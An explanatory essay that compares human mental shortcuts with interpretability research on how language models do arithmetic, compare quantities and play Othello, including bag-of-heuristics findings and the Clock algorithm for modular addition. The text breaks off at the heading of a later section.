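# Do language models use heuristics like human mental shortcuts?

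## What a heuristic is, in people and in language models

A heuristic is a procedure that answers a question from only part of the relevant information, so it is often right but not always. Psychologists use the word for the mental shortcuts behind much of human judgement. Some computer scientists now also use it for procedures they have found inside large language models, the neural networks that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the inner workings of four such models and concluded that the models do arithmetic by adding up the effects of many small, partial rules. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

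A heuristic differs from a general procedure, which gives the right answer over the whole range of a task. Column subtraction, as taught in school, works for any two numbers. Someone who looks at 226 − 68 and thinks "a bit under 160" or "it has to end in 8" is using heuristics. Each thought uses only some of the information in the problem, and neither is enough to determine the answer.

Psychologists do not fully agree on what counts as a heuristic, and their tests are quite different from those used in interpretability, the study of the insides of neural networks. So although people and models are both said to use heuristics, a model doing arithmetic is not necessarily like a person guessing, though it may be.

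### Heuristics in human judgement

The word "heuristic" comes from the Greek for finding out, and it originally had a positive meaning. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, recount that the mathematician George Polya thought heuristics indispensable for finding a proof, as opposed to checking one. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people "satisfice", meaning that they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Early AI researchers relied on heuristics because neither people nor machines can search through every line of play in chess. The word became associated with human error only in the 1970s.

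That change came with the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people replace the difficult task of estimating probabilities and quantities with a few simpler operations. They compared this to how people judge an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks. This usually works, because distant things do look blurrier, but in fog it makes things seem farther away than they are. Such an error is a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of judgement from a standard such as logic or probability theory. The direction of the error gives a clue to the rule that produced it.

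They described three heuristics. In one, called representativeness, people judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. When told of a shy, tidy man called Steve who has a passion for detail, people rank his possible occupations by how well he fits the stereotype of each, so they rank "librarian" high. They largely ignore how many people work in each occupation, though there are far more farmers than librarians. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches, supposedly of members of a group of engineers and lawyers. Some were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for combining evidence with prior odds, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been about 5.4 times higher in the first case. Both sets of people gave essentially the same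 answers, but they used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch.

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly think that more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letters. Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial number and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of UN countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

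Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, argue that these heuristics all involve attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead. Asked how likely it is that Steve is a librarian, for example, people judge how much Steve is like a librarian and give that as their answer. Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, adds that the substitute is an attribute that comes to mind more readily, such as similarity, which people register without trying. Anchoring fits this account less neatly, because somebody who starts from 65 is still trying to estimate the right quantity.

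Attribute substitution fits within dual-process theory, which holds that human thought has a fast, intuitive mode and a slow, deliberate one. Kahneman calls these System 1 and System 2. System 1 is automatic and effortless, while System 2 takes effort, works step by step and can follow explicit rules. System 2 also checks what System 1 produces, but often laxly. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five, and 47 of 93 Princeton students got it wrong. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a more careful version of the theory. In their version, rapid processes supply a default answer, which stands unless a distinctive kind of reasoning intervenes. This reasoning supports hypothetical thinking and relies heavily on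 working memory, the small store in which a person holds things in mind. They concede that some criticisms of other versions are valid.

Kahneman and Frederick relate that the research programme began with a survey of 84 participants at meetings of mathematical psychologists in 1969, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. The participants put far too much trust in small samples, although most could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation. So a person can know a general procedure and still answer by a heuristic. This matters for language models because showing that somebody used a shortcut on one occasion does not show that they have no other method.

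### Take-the-best

Another school of psychologists, around Gerd Gigerenzer, thinks that the study of biases gave heuristics a bad reputation. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define them as "efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information". Error is not part of this definition, so whether a heuristic does worse than a fuller calculation has to be tested. The definition also doesn't limit heuristics to fast intuition, since a person can ignore information deliberately.

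This school also prefers exact models to labels such as "availability", and its best-known model is take-the-best. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) applies it to judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If a person recognises only one of the cities, the procedure picks that one. If the person recognises both, it goes through cues, which are yes-or-no facts about the cities, in order of validity. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city, among pairs where one city has the feature and the other lacks it. For cities of over 100,000 people, having a soccer team in the top league had a validity of 0.87.

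Take Dortmund and Hannover, with three of the cues from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data:

| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Hannover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the top soccer league | 0.87 | yes | no |
| Capital of a federal state | 0.77 | no | yes |
| One-letter code on licence plates | 0.75 | no | yes |

Take-the-best checks the soccer cue and stops there because the cue differs between the two cities. It picks Dortmund, which is correct, since Dortmund had about 599,000 inhabitants and Hannover about 513,000. It does not use the other two cues, so even together they could not have changed the answer.

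A procedure that uses all the cues scores each city by adding up the validities of the features it has. Dortmund scores 0.87 and Hannover 0.77 + 0.75 = 1.52, so the procedure wrongly picks Hannover. Using all nine cues in the data doesn't change either procedure's choice. Take-the-best skips two higher-ranked cues on which the cities tie and still stops at soccer, while the weighted sum still favours Hannover, by 1.52 to 1.43 on the cues that differ.

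One pair of cities is too little evidence to judge take-the-best. For example, it wrongly picks Dortmund over Essen, which was slightly larger but had no team in the league. Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore tested the procedures on every pair of 83 cities, using simulated people with varying knowledge of the cities. On average, take-the-best was right 65.8 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the weighted tally of positive cues, and it looked up fewer than a third of the available facts. The test compared procedures and did not show how often real people reason this way.

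Gigerenzer and Brighton report a stronger result from 20 studies on different topics. Take-the-best predicted new cases better than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting cues, while using 2.4 cues on average compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression fitted the existing data more closely, but some of what it fitted was noise. Take-the-best's advantage depends on the environment. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a heuristic "ecologically rational" to the degree that it suits the structure of the environment where it is used, so the same shortcut can be sensible in one place and poor in another.

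Good performance does not reveal the procedure behind it. Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of a baseball player catching a high ball. The player can fix his gaze on the ball and adjust his running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, which takes him to where the ball comes down without computing the spot. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that the catcher behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, and counting catches would not show which procedure he used. Psychologists have to distinguish such procedures indirectly, but researchers studying a language model can also examine and change its internal parts.

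### How researchers look inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta and the main subject of Nikankin and colleagues' study, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is one token. The prompt "226 − 68 =" therefore has four tokens. Running the network once over the prompt is called a forward pass. It produces one more token, which is "158" if the model answers correctly. To write a longer text, the model adds each new token to the input and repeats the process.

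During a forward pass, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer of the network adds to these vectors. Attention heads first carry information from one position to another, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. In the arithmetic prompts, a few attention heads copy information about a number or the operator to the last position, where the answer has to appear.

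A feed-forward layer is made up of thousands of neurons, and a neuron is simpler than the name suggests. It has two parts: a pattern that it detects in the incoming state, and a fixed vector that it adds to the state when it detects the pattern. The better the match, the larger the neuron's activation, and the more of its vector goes in. If the activations are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the vectors are v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, then the layer's output is simply

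a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Because a neuron's vector has the same form as the state, researchers can apply the final conversion to the vector alone and see which logits it raises. This technique, called the "logit lens", might show that a neuron raises the logits of the numbers from 150 to 180.

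Most of a model's components have little to do with any given task. The subset that carries the task out is its circuit, and researchers look for it by activation patching: they replace a component's activity with its activity on another input and see how the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on one prompt, say "21 + 17 =", and stored the activity of every component. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", but replaced the activity of a single component with the stored one. If that component matters, the probability of 158 should fall, or the probability of 38 should rise. They measured the effect as

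E = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the probability after it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the probability of 38 goes from 0.01 to 0.03 and that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so E is 1.5. A component that makes no difference scores zero.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. Nikankin and colleagues used the average over all their arithmetic prompts. Unlike zero, this average keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a number should come next, and removes only what is specific to each sum.

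Ablation also gives a way to test a proposed circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the model's performance survives. This share is the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

Each score in the formula is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. If the whole model scores 1, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit alone 0.9, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuits reached 0.96 on average. The test used only problems that the model got right, so the figure doesn't cover its mistakes. The figure also shows where the computation happens but not what kind it is, since a circuit for column subtraction and a circuit full of rough guesses could both score 0.96.

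### Two technical definitions

Nikankin and colleagues introduce the word "heuristic" when they examine single neurons to find out what the circuit's components were doing. They recorded a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers in an operation such as subtraction and drew the results as a grid. Many grids showed a pattern that a person could recognise. One neuron was active when the result lay between 150 and 180. Others responded to one of the numbers being in a certain range, or to patterns in remainders. The neuron's vector often favoured the matching answers directly if the pattern depended on both numbers, but tended to supply information for later layers if it depended on only one.

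They then automated the classification. For each prompt, they calculated the neuron's contribution to the correct answer by multiplying its activation by the logit that its vector gives to that answer. They compared the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly with the prompts covered by a candidate rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180". If the overlap exceeded 0.6, they counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. A heuristic here is therefore a role that a neuron plays, which researchers identify from its activity. The definition is somewhat loose, because people drew up the candidate rules by looking at the grids, and an overlap of 0.6 still allows a good deal of activity that the rule does not describe.

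Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, define heuristics by the task instead. Their models had to say which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. A cue counts as heuristic if a rule that uses it alone gives a wrong answer somewhere in the task's range. "Choose the larger number" is heuristic because it picks 110 cm, which is the shorter length. "Choose the larger unit" is also heuristic, because it gets this pair right but fails on 5 m against 900 cm. Cues can be classified this way without examining a model, and Sasaki and colleagues investigate separately whether a given model uses them.

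They remark in a footnote that their definition differs slightly from Nikankin and colleagues'. The difference seems to me larger than "slightly" suggests.

Unlike the other definition, which classifies parts of a network, Sasaki and colleagues' definition classifies rules for a task, so a cue can be heuristic in their sense even if no model has ever used it.

Neither definition is enough to determine whether the model as a whole is using a shortcut. Suppose one neuron responds when a result lies between 150 and 159, and another when it ends in 8. Neither neuron alone determines the answer, but together they identify it as 158, and a complete set of such neurons would get every sum right. The same is possible in Sasaki and colleagues' task. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between two quantities is the difference between their numbers plus the difference between their units. Both differences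 are heuristic cues under the definition, yet a model that added them with equal weight would never make a mistake.

A model that relies on coarse cues will get some answers wrong. Suppose it registers only which number is larger and which unit is larger. The cues are then identical for 110 cm against 1.2 m and for 130 cm against 1.2 m, so the model must give the same answer to both, however it weights the cues, though the right answers differ. To call a whole computation a shortcut, researchers therefore have to know what each cue is, how fine the cues are, and how the model combines them.

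### Shortcut or not, human-like or not

Whether a model uses a shortcut or a general procedure depends on how its computation fits the task. Whether that computation resembles human thought is a separate question. For example, a pocket calculator subtracts by a general procedure that no schoolchild uses. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 may be part of a shortcut, but it would be odd for a person to have memorised that range.

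A model's shortcut can resemble a human one in form, function or cause. It is similar in form if it goes through similar steps, such as stopping at the first good cue, and in function if it does a similar job, such as saving effort or coping with scarce information. It is similar in cause if it was learned in a similar way or if similar limits make it necessary. A shortcut can be similar in one of these ways without being similar in the others. A model whose estimates drift towards an arbitrary number in the prompt makes the same error as the people who watched the wheel of fortune, but we can't tell from the error alone whether the model started from that number and adjusted too little.

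## The view that language models compute with many small heuristics

On this view, a language model's abilities come from many small rules learned from its training data, each covering only part of a task. Nikankin and colleagues compare this view with two alternatives for arithmetic. The model might have learned a reusable algorithm, like the column addition children learn, or it might have memorised the sums in its training data. They conclude that the truth is "somewhere in the middle", because the model has memorised rules that each apply to many sums. It can therefore answer a new sum if enough of its rules apply.

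Rules are more efficient than memorised answers because each rule can apply to many problems. There are 45,451 subtractions that use whole numbers up to 300 and have no negative result. A memorised answer covers one of them, whereas the rule "the result is between 150 and 180" narrows down the answer for 4,216.

If the view is right, disabling the heuristics that apply to a sum should make the model get that sum wrong without affecting most others. Nikankin and colleagues tested this for arithmetic, after tracing how the model gets from the numbers to the answer.

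### From "226 − 68 =" to 158

In Llama3-8B, the first feed-forward layer adds information to each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. A few attention heads then copy this information to the last position. A circuit for subtraction with only six attention heads reached a faithfulness of 0.98, while the circuit for multiplication needed 20 heads and reached only 0.90.

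To find out where the answer first appears, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict it from the model's running state at each layer and position. The classifier succeeded only at the last position, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onward. Nearly all of the circuit's components in those later layers are feed-forward, so the neurons there must do most of the computation that produces the answer.

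The researchers patched these neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for an operation were unique to it. The classification procedure assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Most types concern the range in which a number or result falls, its remainder after division, or the pattern of its digits. Other neurons respond when the two numbers are equal, and some neurons for division favour a set of results with no obvious pattern, such as 4, 5 and 7.

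Several of these rules apply to 226 − 68. One neuron responds when dividing the second number by 50 leaves a remainder of 5 to 25, and the remainder for 68 is 18. Others respond because 226 is even. Later layers can combine facts like these. For example, if both numbers are even, the result must be even. A neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another raises the logits of numbers that end in 8.

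None of these neurons singles out 158 on its own. The table uses made-up logits and a simplified set of four rules to show how their contributions can still combine to favor 158.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 258 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 157 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

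158 would still come first without the rule about even numbers, but it would tie with 258 without the range rule. So if a model works like this, removing one kind of rule should cause some mistakes but should not leave it unable to do arithmetic.

This is roughly what happened in the first ablation experiment. For each heuristic, the researchers set all of its neurons to zero and retested the model on 100 sums that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered sums fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It generally fell less on the others, which matters because zeroing many neurons might damage a model in ways unrelated to the heuristic. The researchers say the fall wasn't larger because other heuristics still favoured the right answer and some neurons don't respond to every sum that their rule covers.

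In the second experiment, the researchers used each sum's numbers and result to work out which heuristics should apply to it, then removed the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to heuristics that did not apply. I think this is better evidence than the first experiment, because the researchers had to predict which neurons a sum would depend on, and their predictions held up in all four models.

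Still, the experiments show that the model needs these neurons, but not that they are its whole method. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 might be part of a bag of heuristics, or it might help write out a result that the model computed more systematically. For instance, the model might use the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers as angles on circles, or the several circles per number described in Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*.

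### Mistakes, training and tokens

A general procedure, correctly carried out, makes no mistakes, but Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and only 84% of multiplications right, all with numbers up to 300. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the model might have too few heuristics for some sums, or might have enough but each contributes too little to the right answer. They compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong.

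The first explanation failed, as the sums with wrong answers had more applicable heuristic neurons on average. The second did a little better, as the neurons raised the correct answer's logit by a slightly higher total for the sums that the model got right. But the difference and the sample were both small, so much about the mistakes remains unexplained. The measure also leaves out how much the neurons raised the wrong answers' logits. In the table above, the model chooses 158 because its total is higher than 168's, however large or small that total is.

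The researchers also asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. To find out, they studied Pythia-6.9B, because its developers had published snapshots from its training. Its heuristics built up gradually. At each snapshot, an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution came from neurons that would still be heuristic neurons at the end of training. Removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so they found no sign of a competing method.

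However, Pythia-6.9B is a poor model in which to look for a more general method. At the end of its training, it got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, but the researchers counted only the whole-number part of each result, so the correct answer was 0 in half of the problems. A model this weak at arithmetic can hardly show whether a better one uses a more general method at some point during training. The experiment does show that heuristics can be a model's main method from early on.

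The most important limit, which Nikankin and colleagues raise themselves, is that all four models represent a number such as 226 as a single token. Column arithmetic works on separate digits, so these models would have to recover the digits before they could use it. A model that processes one digit at a time might well learn a different method. The experiments also left out every sum whose answer was too long for a single token, although a general procedure would be most useful for long numbers.

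### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to compare quantities, a task that, unlike arithmetic, involves units as well as numbers. The obvious general procedure is to convert both quantities to the same unit and compare them.

They measured how close a comparison is by the "quantity margin":

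QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with sizes in metres and logarithms to base 10, this gives

QM = log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

The margin is negative, so the second quantity is larger, and it is near zero, so the comparison is close.

A model could naturally arrive at this number in two ways. It could combine each number with its unit, which gives 0.04 for 110 cm and 0.08 for 1.2 m and amounts to converting both to metres. Or it could compare the two numbers with each other and the two units with each other. The numbers then differ by 1.96 in favour of 110 cm, and the units by 2 in favour of 1.2 m. Both ways are exact if the model does the arithmetic exactly, so if a model never made mistakes, we couldn't tell from its answers which way it used.

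All seven models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. That alone doesn't favour the heuristics explanation, because a model that converted units slightly imprecisely would also do worst on close comparisons.

Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict the model's preference, meaning how much more probable it made one answer than the other. They fitted simple statistical models, each using different information, to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 new ones. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close" comparisons have a margin of at most 0.2 either way, so one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

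| Information used to predict the preference | Variance explained, all comparisons | Variance explained, close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Exact number difference and unit difference | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The last two rows both use the number difference and the unit difference, but the last row uses only their directions, not their sizes, and it predicts the model's preference on close comparisons far better. So the cues are coarse, which makes some mistakes on close comparisons unavoidable.

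The quantity margin hardly varies among close comparisons, so a linear fit could not have explained much of the variance there. Sasaki and colleagues checked this by allowing curved relationships. The margin then predicted preferences better than any other information across all comparisons, but it still predicted the close ones poorly. Some of the 76% may also come from correct answers, because the larger number is the longer length when both lengths are in metres.

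In close comparisons between different metric units, though, the quantity with the larger number always has the smaller unit, so the two cues can predict the model's preference only if it leans fairly consistently towards one of them. Cruder cues, such as the first digit or the number of digits, explained at most 19% of the variance on close comparisons.

### Swapping the differences inside the model

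Sasaki and colleagues then intervened in the models using distributed alignment search, a method that searches for a part of the model's internal state that carries a chosen variable. They used it to find one part for the number difference and another for the unit difference. They then replaced the first part with its value from a second comparison and the second part with its value from a third, and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted.

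For instance, the number difference might come from comparing 500 with 2, which gives about 2.4, and the unit difference from comparing centimetres with metres, which gives −2. The sum is 0.4, so the model should now choose the first quantity, whatever the original question was. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The interventions worked best at the last token of the second unit, where the model has all the information it needs. At every layer reported, interventions there changed the answers as predicted more often than interventions on the alternatives did. The alternatives included the two lengths on a common scale. Interventions on these also worked more often than chance, so the model seems to carry some information about converted lengths as well.

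This is good evidence that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units, but weaker evidence that it uses shortcuts. The researchers predicted the answer after a swap by adding the two exact differences, which is the correct rule for the task, so a model that followed this rule perfectly would also have passed the test. The main evidence for shortcuts therefore comes from the statistical predictions.

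Sasaki and colleagues write that their methods don't uniquely identify the computation, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. They claim only that heuristics explain the models' behaviour better than the alternatives they tried.

### A model that plays Othello

Some of the earliest evidence for this view came from OthelloGPT, a small network built like a language model and trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a disc placed at one end of a line of the opponent's discs captures them if the player already has a disc at the other end. OthelloGPT learned from lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Earlier research had shown that its internal state contains information on which squares are empty and who holds the others, which looks like an understanding of the game. That research did not establish how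 the network works out the board.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), an interim report, concluded that OthelloGPT uses many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. For example, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. It also makes errors when B4 or C4 is not the opponent's, and later layers then have to correct them.

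The researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. Individual neurons in just three of the network's layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing such a neuron from the middle layers usually had little effect, lowering the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

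A reader of the report suggested why a network like OthelloGPT might learn heuristics. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move. OthelloGPT can't do this, because information moves between positions only from earlier layers to later ones. It finishes working out the board after move 20 in a late layer, so the early layers that process move 21 can't use the result. It has to work out the new board largely from half-finished information about the old one, and rules that are probably right are a sensible way to do that.

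That would make the heuristics partly a consequence of the architecture. They still wouldn't be inevitable, since Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a strong chess network represents future moves internally and relies on them in some positions.

Othello is also a comparatively easy case for the view. The board has 64 squares and a finite list of patterns, so a large enough set of local rules can cover every case. Nikankin and colleagues point out that arithmetic is different because no such rule is likely to work for all possible results.

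### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

In 2024, a writer on an AI safety forum generalized from studies like these and proposed that heuristics are "all there is", meaning that they are a good model of everything neural networks compute. The writer suggested that heuristics are perhaps also "all you need", meaning that models could reach human-level intelligence and beyond by learning more heuristics and better ways to combine them. The writer defined a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a logical operation or a fact lookup.

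One commenter objected that no discovery about a network could count against the hypothesis, because any computation can be broken down into simple functions if there is no limit on how many. The writer, who had already called this the hypothesis's greatest weakness, replied that one part of it could be shown to be false, namely the claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics once they have found them. The commenter answered that this claim doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis, since a computer is hard to understand even though it is built from logic gates that are easy to understand.

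The writer also defended the hypothesis by arguing that people would not need to understand very many heuristics at once, that AI could help them, and that the hypothesis would at least encourage researchers to look for what parts of a network do, not only what they represent. Another suggestion in the discussion was to make the hypothesis stricter, for instance by requiring that each heuristic depend on fewer than five others. The writer preferred to wait for more experiments, and conceded that the hypothesis did not yet make many concrete predictions.

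An exchange about ciphers shows how hard it can be to distinguish a bag of heuristics from a general procedure. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was especially good at decoding a shift of 13, which suggests memorisation because that shift is by far the most common on the internet. But it was also better at short shifts than at long ones, although short shifts are not especially common. Another commenter took this as a sign of real, if unreliable, step-by-step reasoning. The writer replied that the model might have one heuristic for moving a letter by one place and a limited ability to repeat it. But repeating a one-place shift is a general procedure for the task. If it counts as a bag of heuristics, so does column subtraction, and there is no longer any difference between a bag of heuristics and a general procedure.

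So the commenters were right about the hypothesis as the writer stated it. Their objection doesn't apply to Nikankin and colleagues or Sasaki and colleagues, who made narrower claims about particular tasks and compared them with alternatives that could have done better.

### The mathematics of 2026

Nikankin and colleagues suggested that, because models lack an algorithm for arithmetic, improving their mathematics "may require fundamental changes to training and architectures" rather than adjustments to the activations of trained models. Models became much better at mathematics over the next two years.

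In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of new results at once. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge says that he steered the search, which began in a simpler setting, and that Claude made a key suggestion towards the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

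Evidence that models subtract with a bag of heuristics is no longer a good reason to think they can't do serious mathematics. But Nikankin and colleagues may not have been wrong, because they wrote only that fundamental changes "may" be needed, and training did change. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to get models to reason at length in writing, rewarding them when a program confirms the answer. Whether that change is fundamental depends partly on the definition, and we can't tell from a finished proof what else the model's developers changed.

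The results also don't show how the newest models compute. These models may have general procedures that Llama3-8B lacked, or they may still rely on bags of heuristics, perhaps larger and better ones, and do mathematics well anyway. Reasoning in writing could help heuristics suffice, because the model runs many forward passes and each can build on the text so far. Nikankin and colleagues studied a single pass, in which the model had to produce the answer at once.

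Suppose the model works out 226 − 68 again, this time in written columns. It starts with the units, where 16 − 8 is 8, and borrows one from the tens. In the tens, 11 − 6 is 5, and it borrows one from the hundreds, which leaves 1. Each step depends only on two digits and whether there was a borrow, so there are only 200 possible cases. A model could memorise all 200 and, if it wrote out the steps correctly, subtract numbers of almost any length. The written steps would then follow a general method of subtraction, even though each forward pass might only look up a memorised case.

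Errors accumulate over long chains of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will get through 100 steps without an error only about 0.6% of the time. If a checker reliably catches each error and the model gets up to three tries at every step, it will succeed almost 99% of the time. Lean can do this checking in mathematics. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, which is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

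The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. With heuristics that may be false, because a rule that fails on certain numbers will probably fail on them again. The model would then have to approach the step differently, for example by splitting a hard multiplication into easier ones. A proof also needs ideas, which a checker can't supply because it only rejects bad steps. Nobody has shown that heuristics alone could supply the ideas behind a proof like Alpöge's.

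Early in 2026, another forum writer described language models as huge collections of shallow circuits, much like lookup tables, that can feed into one another. The writer expected progress to level off, or else to favour abilities that are easy to measure. Progress in mathematics plainly did not level off, but mathematics is among the easiest abilities to measure. Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The forum writer admitted that written reasoning complicated the picture, because it allows far more steps in sequence than one forward pass.

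Sasaki and colleagues saw a small example of this in what a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B wrote before it answered. It often converted the units explicitly and correctly, sometimes in both directions. When one quantity was much larger than the other, it sometimes skipped the conversion and just wrote that the difference was big enough.

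## The view that language models learn general procedures

Some researchers think language models also learn general procedures. A model that does so could still use heuristics for other tasks, or even for parts of the same task.

The best evidence comes from addition, which several networks seem to do with the Clock algorithm, and from completing patterns such as "iac ilege iac", in which the words are random and only their arrangement matters.

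### Addition on a circle

Researchers first found the Clock algorithm in very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. So 55 + 71 is 13 rather than 126.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

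To explain the jump, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how often the numbers from 0 to 112 go round. It stores the point as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the network can do with two identities from school trigonometry:

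cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

If a sum exceeds 112, the angle goes past the starting point to the correct position, so the network needs no extra step to subtract 113.

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single slow circle would be too imprecise, since with k = 1, for example, the numbers on either side of the right answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2 each.

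Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made predictions clearly worse, while keeping only those five reduced prediction error by 70%. The rest of the network's output was therefore mostly noise, and memorised answers could have contributed little.

The network first memorised its training sums, in the first 1,400 passes, and then gradually built the circles. Its results on unseen sums stayed poor during this time, and improved only after weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, had removed most of what it had memorised. So for thousands of passes the network contained much of a general procedure that its answers to new sums did not show.

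*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other researchers gave the Clock its name and found that different training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric solution in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images.

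All these networks learned modular addition and little or nothing else. A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with many other things, so it might well use a messier method.

### Numbers on a helix

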